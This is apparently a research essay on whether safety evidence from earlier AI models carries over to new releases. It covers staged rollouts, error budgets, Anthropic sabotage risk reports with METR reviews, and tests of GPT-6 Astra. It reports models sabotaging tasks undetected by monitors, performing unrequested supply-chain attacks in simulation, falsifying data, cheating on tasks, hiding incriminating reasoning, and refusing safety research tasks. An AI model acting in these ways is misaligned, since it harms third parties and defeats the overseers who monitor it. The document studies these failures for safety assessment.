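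None of these methods predicts the next regime. In Howard and colleagues' setup, a confidence sequence covers the average over the data so far, and that average may change. Suppose a model fails in 1 of every 10,000 sessions over its first 100,000 sessions. A new attack then spreads, and the model fails in 1 of every 100 over the next 1,000. Its average hazard is now about 2 in 10,000. A confidence sequence that covers that average is correct, even though the current hazard is fifty times higher.

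### After an alarm

A developer knows when it has replaced a model, but it gets no notice when attackers find a new technique. A monitor may raise an alarm some time after the change, and the developer then has to decide which sessions came before the change and which came after.

Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, construct a set of dates that contains the date of the change with a stated probability. For each possible date, they simulate data with a change at that date and run the same monitor on the simulated data. They then keep the dates that fit the monitor's results on the real data. The method requires some knowledge of how the data behave before and after a change.

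Many monitors are certain to raise an alarm eventually, even if nothing changes. Saha and Ramdas prove that, for these monitors, no set of dates up to the alarm can have an unconditional 95% guarantee of containing the date of the change, because the alarm may come before the change. They can still guarantee 95% coverage among cases where the alarm was not false.

This can show the developer which old sessions to distrust, but it does not bound the new hazard. The sessions just before the alarm are a biased sample for bounding it, since an unusual number of failures among them may have triggered the alarm. The simplest valid approach is to start a new count at the alarm, under the rules already written down. The new bound then holds if the hazard stays constant from that point.

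Monitoring can't replace the new count, because a lack of alarms doesn't show that a system is safe. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, want developers of predictive medical models to fix thresholds and error rates in advance. They cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release. Their proposed test starts from the assumption that performance has fallen by no more than an agreed margin and looks for evidence against it. This is reasonable for raising alarms, but a certificate has to start from the assumption that the hazard is too high. Otherwise a model could pass because nobody had judged enough sessions to find a failure.

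### Widening use in stages

When the count restarts from zero, a developer can rarely collect enough sessions before release to support a strict bound, so most of the record has to come from actual use. In a staged rollout, the developer expands use in steps and sizes each step according to the clean record so far.

A simple version needs no prior belief. After n clean sessions the 95% bound on the hazard is 3/n, so the next m sessions will produce at most m × 3/n failures on average. Suppose the developer permits the next stage only if this figure is at most 0.3, which keeps the chance of any failure in the stage to about 26% or less. Then m can be at most n/10, so the record grows by at most 10% a stage, from 10,000 sessions to 11,000, then 12,100. Since 1.1^97 is just over 10,000, reaching 100 million sessions takes 97 stages. At one stage a week, that is nearly two years without a change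 to the system, far longer than frontier developers usually wait.

Certifiers of airliners face a larger gap. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, put the flights that one aircraft type makes over its lifetime at perhaps 100 million to a billion, while flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000. They argue that certifiers rely on a substantial probability that the software contains no dangerous faults at all. If that probability is P, and faulty software would fail on a share f of flights, the chance of n flights without a software failure is

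P + (1 − P)(1 − f)^n.

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the total never falls below P. Even so, Rushby and colleagues think the evidence at certification has to cover only about the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than the whole lifetime of the type. If those months are free of failures, they help to justify the next six with a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues offer this as an explanation of how certification already works. In 2014 they were still proposing experiments to find out whether the numbers are realistic and whether certifiers find the account plausible.

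Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turned the idea into a rule for self-driving cars. The assessor states only P. An imagined opponent then gives the faulty system whatever hazard makes the forecast worst. After n clean demands, the chance that the next k × n are also clean is at least the smallest value, over all x between 0 and 1, of

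[P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)x],

where x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first n demands. For each value of k, this gives the P that an assessor needs in order to be 95% confident that the next stage will be clean. The first row below applies the formula to the 10% stages of the plain rule, and the other values of P come from Bishop and colleagues.

| Growth of the record per stage | Stages from 10,000 to 100 million sessions | P needed for 95% confidence in the next stage |
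|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 51 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 23 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 14 | 0.82 |
| 500% | 6 | 0.92 |

Prior knowledge therefore shortens the rollout. An assessor who is 82% sure that the system has no dangerous faults can double the record at each stage and finish in 14 stages instead of 97. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a company requires 90% confidence and has enough prior belief to set k at 3. It runs one test car for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. Those 13 car-months without an accident support another 39, or a little over four more months with nine cars.

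This approach requires an assumption that is hard to defend for a language model. Bishop and colleagues find it plausible for a machine with a simple safety monitor in a controlled place such as a mine, but not for cars on public roads, and a model that accepts any text is even further from the simple case. An assessor can instead assume that the hazard is probably below some small value, but then no clean record can support a bound lower than that value, as with ε in the earlier formula.

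The 95% also applies to only one step at a time. A developer who starts with P = 0.29 can be 95% confident in each 10% step when it comes, but before the first step, the worst-case chance of getting through all 97 without a failure is only about 29%. Small steps let the developer proceed on weak evidence, but there is a good chance of having to turn back.

### Who joins at each stage

The arithmetic assumes that each new stage is like the ones before it. Software companies can arrange this. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes phased releases in which the company typically selects each stage's users at random from all its customers. The first 1% of users then resemble the other 99%, so widening the release does not change the mix of demands.

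AI developers often widen access by category instead, from employees to vetted companies to the public. Each step is a regime change. The record from vetted companies doesn't carry over to the public unless the developer can meet the conditions of the class-by-class bound. Otherwise the count must restart at each category, with small random samples from the new group. Even random selection can leave gaps while the numbers are small. Bishop and colleagues point out that one test car can't sample all the regions where the fleet will later drive.

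Permission also runs out sooner when use grows. If a fleet stays the same size and k is 5, one clean year supports five more. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time, and one clean year supports only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, more years. Access to a language model can grow much faster than a fleet of cars. With the same k, ten weeks at 1,000 sessions a week would support 50,000 more sessions. After a public launch at 100,000 sessions a week, that permission would run out in half a week.

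### Dividing the error across releases

Restarting the count gives each new system a valid certificate of its own, but the chance of at least one false certificate grows with the number of systems tested. Suppose a developer tests 20 systems in turn, each with a hazard exactly at the unsafe threshold, and the tests are independent. Each system has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of at least one false certificate is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The same arithmetic applies to a developer who edits a failing system and tests it again. If the edits don't change the hazard, ten attempts have about a 40% chance of producing a certificate.

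This is the worst case. A system with twice the threshold hazard passes only 0.25% of the time, so the chance of at least one false certificate among 20 such systems is about 5%.

The developer can keep the overall chance of a false certificate to 5% by dividing the 5% between the releases. With 20 planned releases, each gets 0.25%. The number of clean sessions needed depends on the logarithm of the error rate, so it rises much more slowly than the error rate falls. To certify a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, each release needs about 5,990 clean sessions, twice the 2,995 needed at a 5% error rate.

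A developer who doesn't know how many releases there will be can use shares that shrink fast enough to stay within the total. Li and colleagues give a formula for dividing a risk tolerance over an unlimited number of stages, which works equally well for releases. With a total of 5%, the t-th release gets about 3.1% divided by t². The first release needs about 3,480 clean sessions, the tenth 8,080 and the hundredth 12,680. The developer has to fix these shares, or the rule that generates them, in advance and use one for every restart, including any after a failure.

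Feng and colleagues regard an error budget for all time as too strict in most cases, because a protocol that uses up its budget without recovering any loses the power to approve even good updates. They let the developer recover the share used by each old test after a set period. In their simulations, the expected number of bad approvals in a window of 15 time points had to stay below 0.2. This guarantee is weaker than a limit for all time, because false approvals can still accumulate from one window to the next. They note that the FDA in effect goes further by giving each new clinical trial a fresh error allowance.

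Small declines can also accumulate when each version is compared only with its predecessor, a problem medical statisticians call *bio-creep*. Feng and colleagues simulated a maker whose updates to a diagnostic model alternately traded a little sensitivity (the share of ill patients that the model detects) for specificity (the share of healthy patients that it clears), and the reverse. Each update was within the permitted margin of 5 percentage points, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. The decline continued when each model was compared with the last approved one, but was kept under control when each was compared with all earlier approved models. In certification, if each model were allowed to be 10% more hazardous than the one before, the twentieth successor could be almost seven times as hazardous as the original. A fixed target such as 1 in 1,000 prevents this because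 it stays the same for every model.

Even with an error budget, conditions must stay stable during each test. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that existing methods for controlling errors over a series of updates work only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. A separate count for each regime requires the hazard to be stable only within that regime. But if conditions change too often for a test to finish within one regime, no division of the budget will help. Feng and colleagues reach the same conclusion about medical models whose relative performance keeps changing, because earlier data are then of little use for predicting the future.

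### The risk to the first users

The main criticism of this view is ethical. If the old record counts for nothing, the first users of a new system have no certificate to rely on, and their sessions supply the evidence that protects everyone else. Some may not know they are part of a test.

Defenders reply that someone has to be first under any policy, and that small stages limit how many people a bad system can harm. A model with a hazard of 1 in 100,000 per session has about a 90% chance of completing 10,000 sessions without a failure. If the developer then opened it to everyone and took no action for 100 million sessions, about 1,000 would end in harm. Under the rule of 10% stages, if the developer stops at the end of any stage with a failure, the average number of harmful sessions is at most about 1.1. The average is this low because the first failure tends to come while the stages are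 still small compared with the average of 100,000 sessions between failures.

The developer can make this limit explicit. In Li and colleagues' method, the company sets a budget for total harm before the release and decides what probability of exceeding it to accept. After each stage, an algorithm estimates the remaining budget and calculates how many users can join next. If it estimates that the budget has run out, nobody new receives the update. The method was designed for business losses that the company can measure on every user, so its estimates would improve much more slowly for a harm that appears once in 100,000 sessions. A harm budget still applies, provided that one failure uses up only a small part of it.

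That condition does not hold when a single failure can do large-scale, irreversible damage. A limit of 0.3 expected failures per stage may be tolerable for rude replies, but not for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. If the developer lowered the limit to 0.001, each stage could add only one session for every 3,000 already completed, so going from 10,000 sessions to 100 million would take about 27,600 stages.

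Small stages also protect people only if the developer learns of a failure in time and can stop the use that caused it. Someone who gets dangerous instructions from a model may not act on them for a year, by which time the model has passed many more stages with an apparently clean record. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't take back the copies people have downloaded, so it can't stop their use by withholding a later stage. In cases like these, the evidence has to come from tests in which a failure hurts nobody, such as attacks on a simulated network, and it counts only to the extent that those tests match real use.

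## The view that structured judgement must replace the statistical certificate

Some of the worst harms are hard to test safely. A developer can let a model attack a simulated network, but it can't easily stage a year in which a model quietly corrupts the developer's safety research. Supporters of the fifth view conclude that counting failures is the wrong method for such harms. They want developers to argue that the risk is acceptable using several kinds of evidence, such as what the model can do, how it was trained, what auditors found and who monitors it in use. Engineers call this kind of structured argument a *safety case*.

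Experience with earlier models is usually part of the argument, but here it only has to make a conclusion about the new model more credible, not produce a statistical bound. Somebody has to judge how much credibility it adds. Anthropic has published several such arguments about its Claude models, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed some of them.

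### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic wrote its first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for requirements that its safety policy might later impose. *Sabotage* here means harmful action that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide a flaw in its developer's security code for a later model to exploit. The report does not cover deliberate misuse by people.

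The pilot concerns Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) based its case on the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and the monitoring and security around it. The company warned that significantly weakening any one of these could substantially raise the risk. It concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible", and added that nobody understood the routes to catastrophe well enough for its staff to agree on a probability.

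The earlier model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 3.7. Many people inside and outside Anthropic had used it, and researchers had spent several person-years looking for signs of dangerous goals. They found no viable attempt at sabotage. Anthropic judged the differences between the two models small enough for this experience to give "partial reassurance" about Opus 4.

It also concluded from the old record that its past models had not behaved very differently in real use than in testing. If the same is true of Opus 4, the tests on Opus 4 are a better guide to its behaviour in use than they would otherwise be. This argument assumes that testing predicts real behaviour about as well for Opus 4 as for the past models, not that they all fail equally often.

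### Which later models the pilot covered

Anthropic listed thirteen claims that would have to remain true for the pilot to cover a later model, each with an example of what could undermine it. Some of them are:

| Claim that must remain true | What could undermine it |
|---|---|
| Every widely used new model has had an audit | A newly fine-tuned model goes into broad use without one |
| An audit like Opus 4's would still work | Reasoning ability improves by about three months of early-2025 progress |
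| Tests can detect skill at deception | A new method lets a model fail a sabotage test less than half as often as Opus 4 |
| Many people can see what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff have a meaningful view of its behaviour |
| Progress is gradual | A model has at least five times the reinforcement-learning episodes of the last covered model |
| No other major AI developer uses Claude at scale | Credible information shows that one does |

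Small patches could skip the audit if they used less than 5% of the computation used for the original fine-tuning (later training that shapes a model's behaviour) and Anthropic didn't expect them to change the model's goals.

These conditions resemble the limits on change that would keep a class-by-class bound valid, and most are specific enough to check. However, no calculation connects the 5%, the 25 staff or the factor of five to a level of risk, so meeting all thirteen conditions doesn't show how much the risk could have changed.

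Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 met the conditions after giving it a lighter audit, seeing no new cause for concern, and going through the thirteen claims one by one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not meet them. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both models recognised more often that they were being tested. All three models came out before Anthropic finished the report in October 2025, so the pilot safety case was already out of date for two of them, just as a statistical certificate could have been.

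### How the Opus 4.6 report uses experience with earlier models

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 states the argument more fully. If earlier models had consistently pursued dangerous goals, their wide use in fairly high-stakes work would probably have produced warning signs. Anthropic saw none, and infers that its usual training process tends to produce models without such goals. Opus 4.6 is similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and ability, so Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" to consistently pursue dangerous goals.

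Anthropic's assumption that Opus 4.6 is similar to Opus 4.5 serves the same purpose as a no-worse-than belief, but Anthropic doesn't give it a probability. The assumption is also weaker, since it allows Opus 4.6 to be somewhat worse as long as it isn't dramatically different. Anthropic can allow this because it expects its tests to catch a smaller change.

Anthropic says the argument needs a similar predecessor that has been widely used and closely watched, and that isn't much less capable than the new model. It can't show in advance that all future models will be safe. The argument could also fail if someone tampered with the training data to change a model's goals without changing its abilities. A model might also decide that it can't risk being caught and do nothing suspicious for many months after release. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely at present, because it would expect less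 careful models to have revealed the problem first.

The argument also plays a limited role in the report. It is one of three reasons for the claim that models from the current training process are unlikely to have dangerous goals. The other two are that the training gives little incentive for such goals, and that researchers who tried to create misaligned models found it difficult to make them consistent or subtle. The report adds two more claims to this one: an audit found no such goals, and Opus 4.6 probably couldn't have hidden them from the audit. Anthropic says none of the three claims is enough by itself.

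How much the old record supports depends on how well Anthropic could detect problems. Its tests had done well in one respect, since the lesser faults that appeared in use had generally appeared in testing too. The nearest exception was that Opus 4.5 sometimes refused safety research tasks for dubious reasons, which Anthropic missed but the UK's AI Security Institute found before release.

Anthropic's monitoring of how its staff use Claude is harder to assess. For more than 90% of employees, a supervising model checks at least 10% of the code changes and commands that Claude produces, and flags about 10,000 a week. A second model removes common false alarms, and a researcher reads summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. The supervising model caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks in a test, but Anthropic didn't test the second model in the same way, so nobody knows how many real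 attacks would have reached the researcher.

### What METR accepted and what it doubted

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low but complained that it was unclear how much each kind of evidence mattered, including the model's continuity with its predecessors. METR disagreed mainly with Anthropic's argument that a model would need to write out its reasoning to deceive anyone effectively. It replied that training could make simple deception almost instinctive, so that the written reasoning would show little sign of it. METR still considered this unlikely for Opus 4, because of the model's limited abilities and because of experience with previous models. It therefore relied partly on the continuity argument whose weight it had found unclear.

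The review also led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Anthropic had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on what models write in their reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. If training punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, their absence from its reasoning is weaker evidence that it has none.

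METR was more sceptical about continuity in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), judging that the changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 might be too large for the older model's behaviour to provide strong assurance about the newer one. It called this a minor issue and still accepted Anthropic's claim about what its training tends to produce. But Opus 4.6 may have recognised many of the audit's scenarios as tests, so METR was uncertain about a separate claim, that the model couldn't have hidden dangerous goals from the audit.

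METR's own measurements gave some reason to doubt the similarity. METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks and five in which Opus 4.5 did. The comparison is rough because the setup and detection methods differed between the two models. Cheating on a programming task is also very different from sabotage, but the higher count suggests that the newer model had changed in a way that bears on its goals.

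Evidence about the model's ability was also limited. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that most tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five first answered that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, or was likely to be able to within three months with better tools. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

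METR nevertheless agreed that the overall risk was very low. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This evidence comes from the new model's own record, so it doesn't depend on a link between models. But it came after the release, so it can't have supported the decision to release. It is also weak evidence about the dangers the report mainly addresses, which involve work inside Anthropic and harm that may appear much later.

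### The change of grade in 2026

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) again rated the risk very low, but higher than for earlier, less capable models. In August the company raised the rating from "very low" to "low".

Accounts differ on the reason for the change. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes it to recent cybersecurity incidents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company as finding that its claims support "very low", but choosing "low" out of caution because uncertainty had increased. The two accounts are compatible if the incidents made Anthropic less sure of its argument without showing that sabotage had become more likely. Mowshowitz also notes that the grade would not fall below "low" anyway, because another claim in the report covers models that somebody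 has deliberately made misaligned, and Anthropic grades that risk as low.

If the grade changed because the new model was more dangerous, "very low" may still have been right for its predecessors. If Anthropic had instead come to doubt its methods, the same doubt applies to the earlier reports that used them. In the earlier calculation by Bishop and colleagues, doubt about an argument contributed far more risk than the argument itself claimed, which suggests that such doubt should have counted from the start.

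Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 still uses experience with earlier models as the first of four grounds for believing that no severe misalignment has gone undiscovered across a wide range of uses. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on this experience, and also "unlikely" based on its audits. Two other grounds, based on how training works, support only "somewhat unlikely". Taking all four together, Anthropic concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

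Four grounds are stronger than one only to the extent that they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. A model that could hide its goals from an audit could probably also hide them in ordinary use, so a clean audit and a clean record could both be misleading. Mowshowitz finds the broad conclusion plausible but doubts that Anthropic would notice every problem, because the company missed unintended internet access in its own evaluations until a later review.

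Nobody can recalculate a verbal grade, so trust in it depends heavily on who checks it and on what terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. METR wants future agreements to drop the general veto, which would give readers more reason to trust a favourable review.

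### What links the old model to the new one

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed applying safety cases earlier, by requiring developers to make one before a frontier training run may continue. The finished model doesn't exist at that stage, so the argument would have to depend on previous models and on tests of partly trained versions.

The arguments assume different links between models, and none of them yields a number for the hazard:

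| Argument | Assumed link | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 | Similar design and scale; testing predicts real use as well as before | Partial reassurance in support of a verbal grade |
| Pilot: Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 | Thirteen claims remain true | The same verbal grade |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Similar training and ability | A verbal grade |
| Mythos Preview update | Experience with earlier models is relevant | A verbal grade and a ranking |
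| August 2026 report | Experience with earlier models is relevant | A verbal grade |
| METR on the public use of Opus 4.6 | None, because the record is the new model's own | More confidence in the same grade |
| OpenAI's proposal | Earlier models and partly trained versions resemble the finished one | A decision on whether to continue |

The reports do contain numbers, but these mostly measure abilities. In SHADE-Arena, one of the sabotage tests in the pilot, a model has to complete a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. When the models could reason in private, Opus 4 succeeded 26% of the time and Sonnet 3.7 16%. When the monitor could read their reasoning, Opus 4 never succeeded and Sonnet 3.7 succeeded 11% of the time. Opus 4, the newer model, was more dangerous only when its reasoning was private, so even a ranking of models depends on how people will run them.

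### How risk can rise by small steps

Bio-creep, the build-up of small declines that Feng and colleagues simulated in medical software, can also affect safety arguments that compare each model only with the one before it.

One of the pilot's conditions compares the amount of training with that of the last covered model, so a series of models could each have just under five times as many training episodes as the one before. The fourth successor would have almost 625 times as many as Opus 4, without any step breaking the condition. Other conditions would stop such a series much sooner, because they compare each new model with Opus 4. But the Opus 4.6 report measures the same three months of progress from Opus 4.6, so the starting point moves with each new report.

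Verbal grades make a rise in risk harder to see. Suppose "very low" covers any yearly risk of catastrophe up to 1 in 1,000. A developer could start at 1 in 100,000 and double the risk with each of six releases, a 64-fold increase, without changing the grade. The Mythos Preview update shows that risk can rise within a grade and that a developer can reveal the rise by adding a ranking.

The choice of baseline raises a similar problem between companies. Suppose five developers offer models that give nearly the same help to someone trying to build a weapon. Each can truthfully say that its model adds almost nothing, because the other four are available. Together, the five models could add a large risk compared with a world that had none of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 therefore considers both how much risk its systems add to that from other developers and how much risk there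 would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The second question guards better against small steps, provided the answer is compared with a fixed limit.

### Harms that leave nothing to count

Defenders of structured judgement can accept all of this and still say that the statistical certificate would do no better. AI sabotage has not yet caused a catastrophe, and a developer can't wait for several catastrophes before estimating how often they occur.

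Attempts at sabotage might be easier to count, and the pilot has enough detail for a rough calculation. In the first week that Anthropic's staff used Opus 4, they ran about 15,000 sessions with its coding tool, and Sonnet 3.7 reviewed more than 95% of them. Anthropic's monitoring of staff use found nothing that would significantly weaken its security. If Sonnet 3.7 had recognised every serious attempt, finding none that week would put an upper bound on the rate of about 1 in 4,800 sessions. In a separate test, Sonnet 3.7 caught only half of a set of subtle artificial attacks. That detection rate would double the bound to 1 in 2,400 sessions, or about six attempts a week at the same level of use.

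Structured judgement can support stronger conclusions than a statistical certificate because it can use knowledge of causes. A model that makes obvious mistakes after less than an hour is unlikely to carry out a secret plan that takes weeks of careful work, however many sessions people run. Similarly, failed efforts to produce subtly misaligned models suggest that a small change in training wouldn't create one by accident. Such knowledge also helps to tell a harmless patch from a change that matters.

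But causal arguments that rest on what a model cannot do can weaken as models improve and become more able to do damage. In the pilot, Anthropic could say that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. By the time of the Opus 4.6 report, the model was highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a specialist hours.

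### Can anyone score a verbal grade?

The main objection to judgement is that nobody can check how accurate it is. If a forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of a thousand events, about ten should happen, and a very different number would show that the forecaster is miscalibrated. A risk grade of "very low" can't be tested in a similar way. A year without a catastrophe is consistent with both "very low" and "low".

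Verbal ratings are also hard to combine. According to Mowshowitz, the August report divides each risk into the chance that a problem exists, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Suppose the chance and the share are both rated "low", which one reader takes to mean 5% and another 20%. Multiplying the chance by the share gives 0.25% for the first reader and 4% for the second, a sixteenfold difference even though both accept the same argument.

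Replacing the words with probabilities would remove that ambiguity, but forecasts of catastrophe would still be hard to check. Suppose one developer estimates the yearly risk at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100. The chance of a hundred years without a catastrophe is about 90% on the first estimate and 37% on the second, so even a record that long would only modestly favour the lower estimate.

People can check the argument's premises more quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters had been off for its contractors for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed this in August and downgraded a safety verdict from February. The February report had listed such filters among its protections, so the discovery counted against the argument even without any known attack.

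Developers can also make predictions about events that are common enough to count. METR asked Anthropic to make more predictions of what its models would be able to do, and to give some indication of how often misbehaviour would have to occur to count as evidence of dangerous goals. Anthropic could, for instance, have predicted that Opus 4.6 would cheat on programming tasks no more often than Opus 4.5. If the setup and detection method were the same for both models, METR's count would have tested the claim that the two were similar. A correct prediction wouldn't establish the probability of sabotage, but a run of wrong ones would be a good reason to distrust the developer's next estimate that the risk is "very low".

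## Whether changes to frontier AI systems do move the hazard

The disagreement between these views would matter little if hazards barely changed from one release to the next, because a developer could apply an old record to a new system and seldom be wrong, even without a guarantee. Researchers have begun to measure such changes, mostly in tests rather than in ordinary use. The fullest comparison is between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026.

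### One new model, opposite results

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined Astra before its release. It gave the model hard cybersecurity exercises in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident, to see whether it would attack outsiders to get the answer. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the whole environment, so the attacks could not harm anyone. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

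In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on) that the instructions had not asked for. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

That account doesn't give the number of runs, but if AISI ran Astra and Sol equally often, the smallest number that produces both percentages is 48 runs each, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. The 95% intervals would then be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Astra's rate was 4.7 times Sol's on those counts, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 15. These ranges would be narrower if AISI did more runs, but wider if the runs repeated only a few scenarios. GPT-5.5's zero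 is hard to interpret because AISI used a smaller set of tests for that model. Even 48 runs without an attack would be consistent with a rate of up to 6%, about the same as Sol's.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, contains mostly opposite results for the same two models. The first row below is AISI's result, and the others come from the card.

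| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an unrequested attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacked an off-limits service planted in a hard cybersecurity task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning in simulated office work | 64% | 19% |
| Obeyed hostile instructions hidden in outside content, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
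| Took a seriously misaligned action on an employee's coding task | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The last row is closest to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks its employees had given a coding agent, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had both models produce that turn with simulated tools. A monitoring model flagged 73 serious actions by Sol and 34 by Astra. If the flags are independent, the true reduction lies between about 30% and 69%.

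The first two rows are harder to reconcile, since both come from difficult cybersecurity tasks with safeguards off. But OpenAI's forbidden target was a service inside the test setup, while AISI's were open-source projects on a simulated internet. AISI's figure also counts completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness, and Astra is the more skilled model.

Whether Astra is safer than Sol therefore depends on the mix of demands. If more than about 1 in 320 of a user's tasks resemble AISI's scenarios and the rest are like the tasks of OpenAI's employees, Astra fails more often than Sol overall. This calculation counts a simulated attack and a flagged coding action as equally bad and ignores the filters, so it only illustrates how small a share of demands can reverse the comparison.

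### Which results to trust

OpenAI built its tests of harmful requests around cases that existing models handled badly, and generated its jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals) by attacking past models. Such tests are biased in favor of newer models. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of prompts, but on different ones. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 100%, although neither is safer. OpenAI says it expected older models to score lower on its jailbreak test for this reason.

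AISI based its scenarios on recent incidents with earlier models. Selecting scenarios this way would, if anything, have favoured Astra, so Astra's worse result is harder to dismiss.

The 53% fall in serious flags was measured by a monitor that relied on each model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. If the monitor was half as likely to catch a serious action by Astra as one by Sol, nearly all of the measured improvement would disappear.

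Both models also sometimes recognised that they were in a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that ran the data-falsification test, found that Astra expressed this awareness in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were therefore weak evidence of the model's real tendencies. Awareness could also have inflated AISI's figure, because a model may attack more freely if it believes the scenario is simulated. AISI calls this its main limitation, but thinks Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

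### A successor that missed the bar

OpenAI had presented Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but it shelved the planned October 2026 release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation, or on telling users accurately what it had done.

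This shows that training for an improvement was not enough to produce an acceptable one. It doesn't establish that GPT-6.1 was worse than GPT-6, because a model can improve on its predecessor and still miss a threshold, especially if the company has raised the threshold after a series of incidents.

The decision also makes it harder to count how often successors turn out worse. OpenAI did release a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, about two weeks before AISI published test results for it in December, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. A count of public releases would include GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 but miss the version between them. That count may suit customers, who receive only models that passed the developer's tests, but a count for employees who use models before those tests are complete should also include the versions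 that failed.

### When the new model can do more

A new model can raise the hazard even if it misbehaves no more often than the old one, because more of its attempts may succeed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built without deliberate weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168.

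The models were instructed to break in, so the test measures their ability, not their inclination. AISI had also switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. But for harms that require breaking into a well-protected network, Sol's clean record may have depended on its lack of skill, a limit Astra doesn't share. A new model that attempts harmful intrusions half as often as the old one, but succeeds every time instead of once in 100 attempts, would have fifty times the hazard.

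### Changes in how a model runs

The clearest evidence that deployment conditions matter comes from changing the instructions given to one model. OpenAI's card reports that in AISI's attack simulation, Astra behaved as feared in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%, 95% interval 9.5% to 15.2%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra behaved this way in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%, 95% interval 0.1% to 1.4%), a thirtyfold drop without any change to the model. The 12.0% is well below the 29.2% that AISI published later, presumably because the two counts use different scenarios or criteria.

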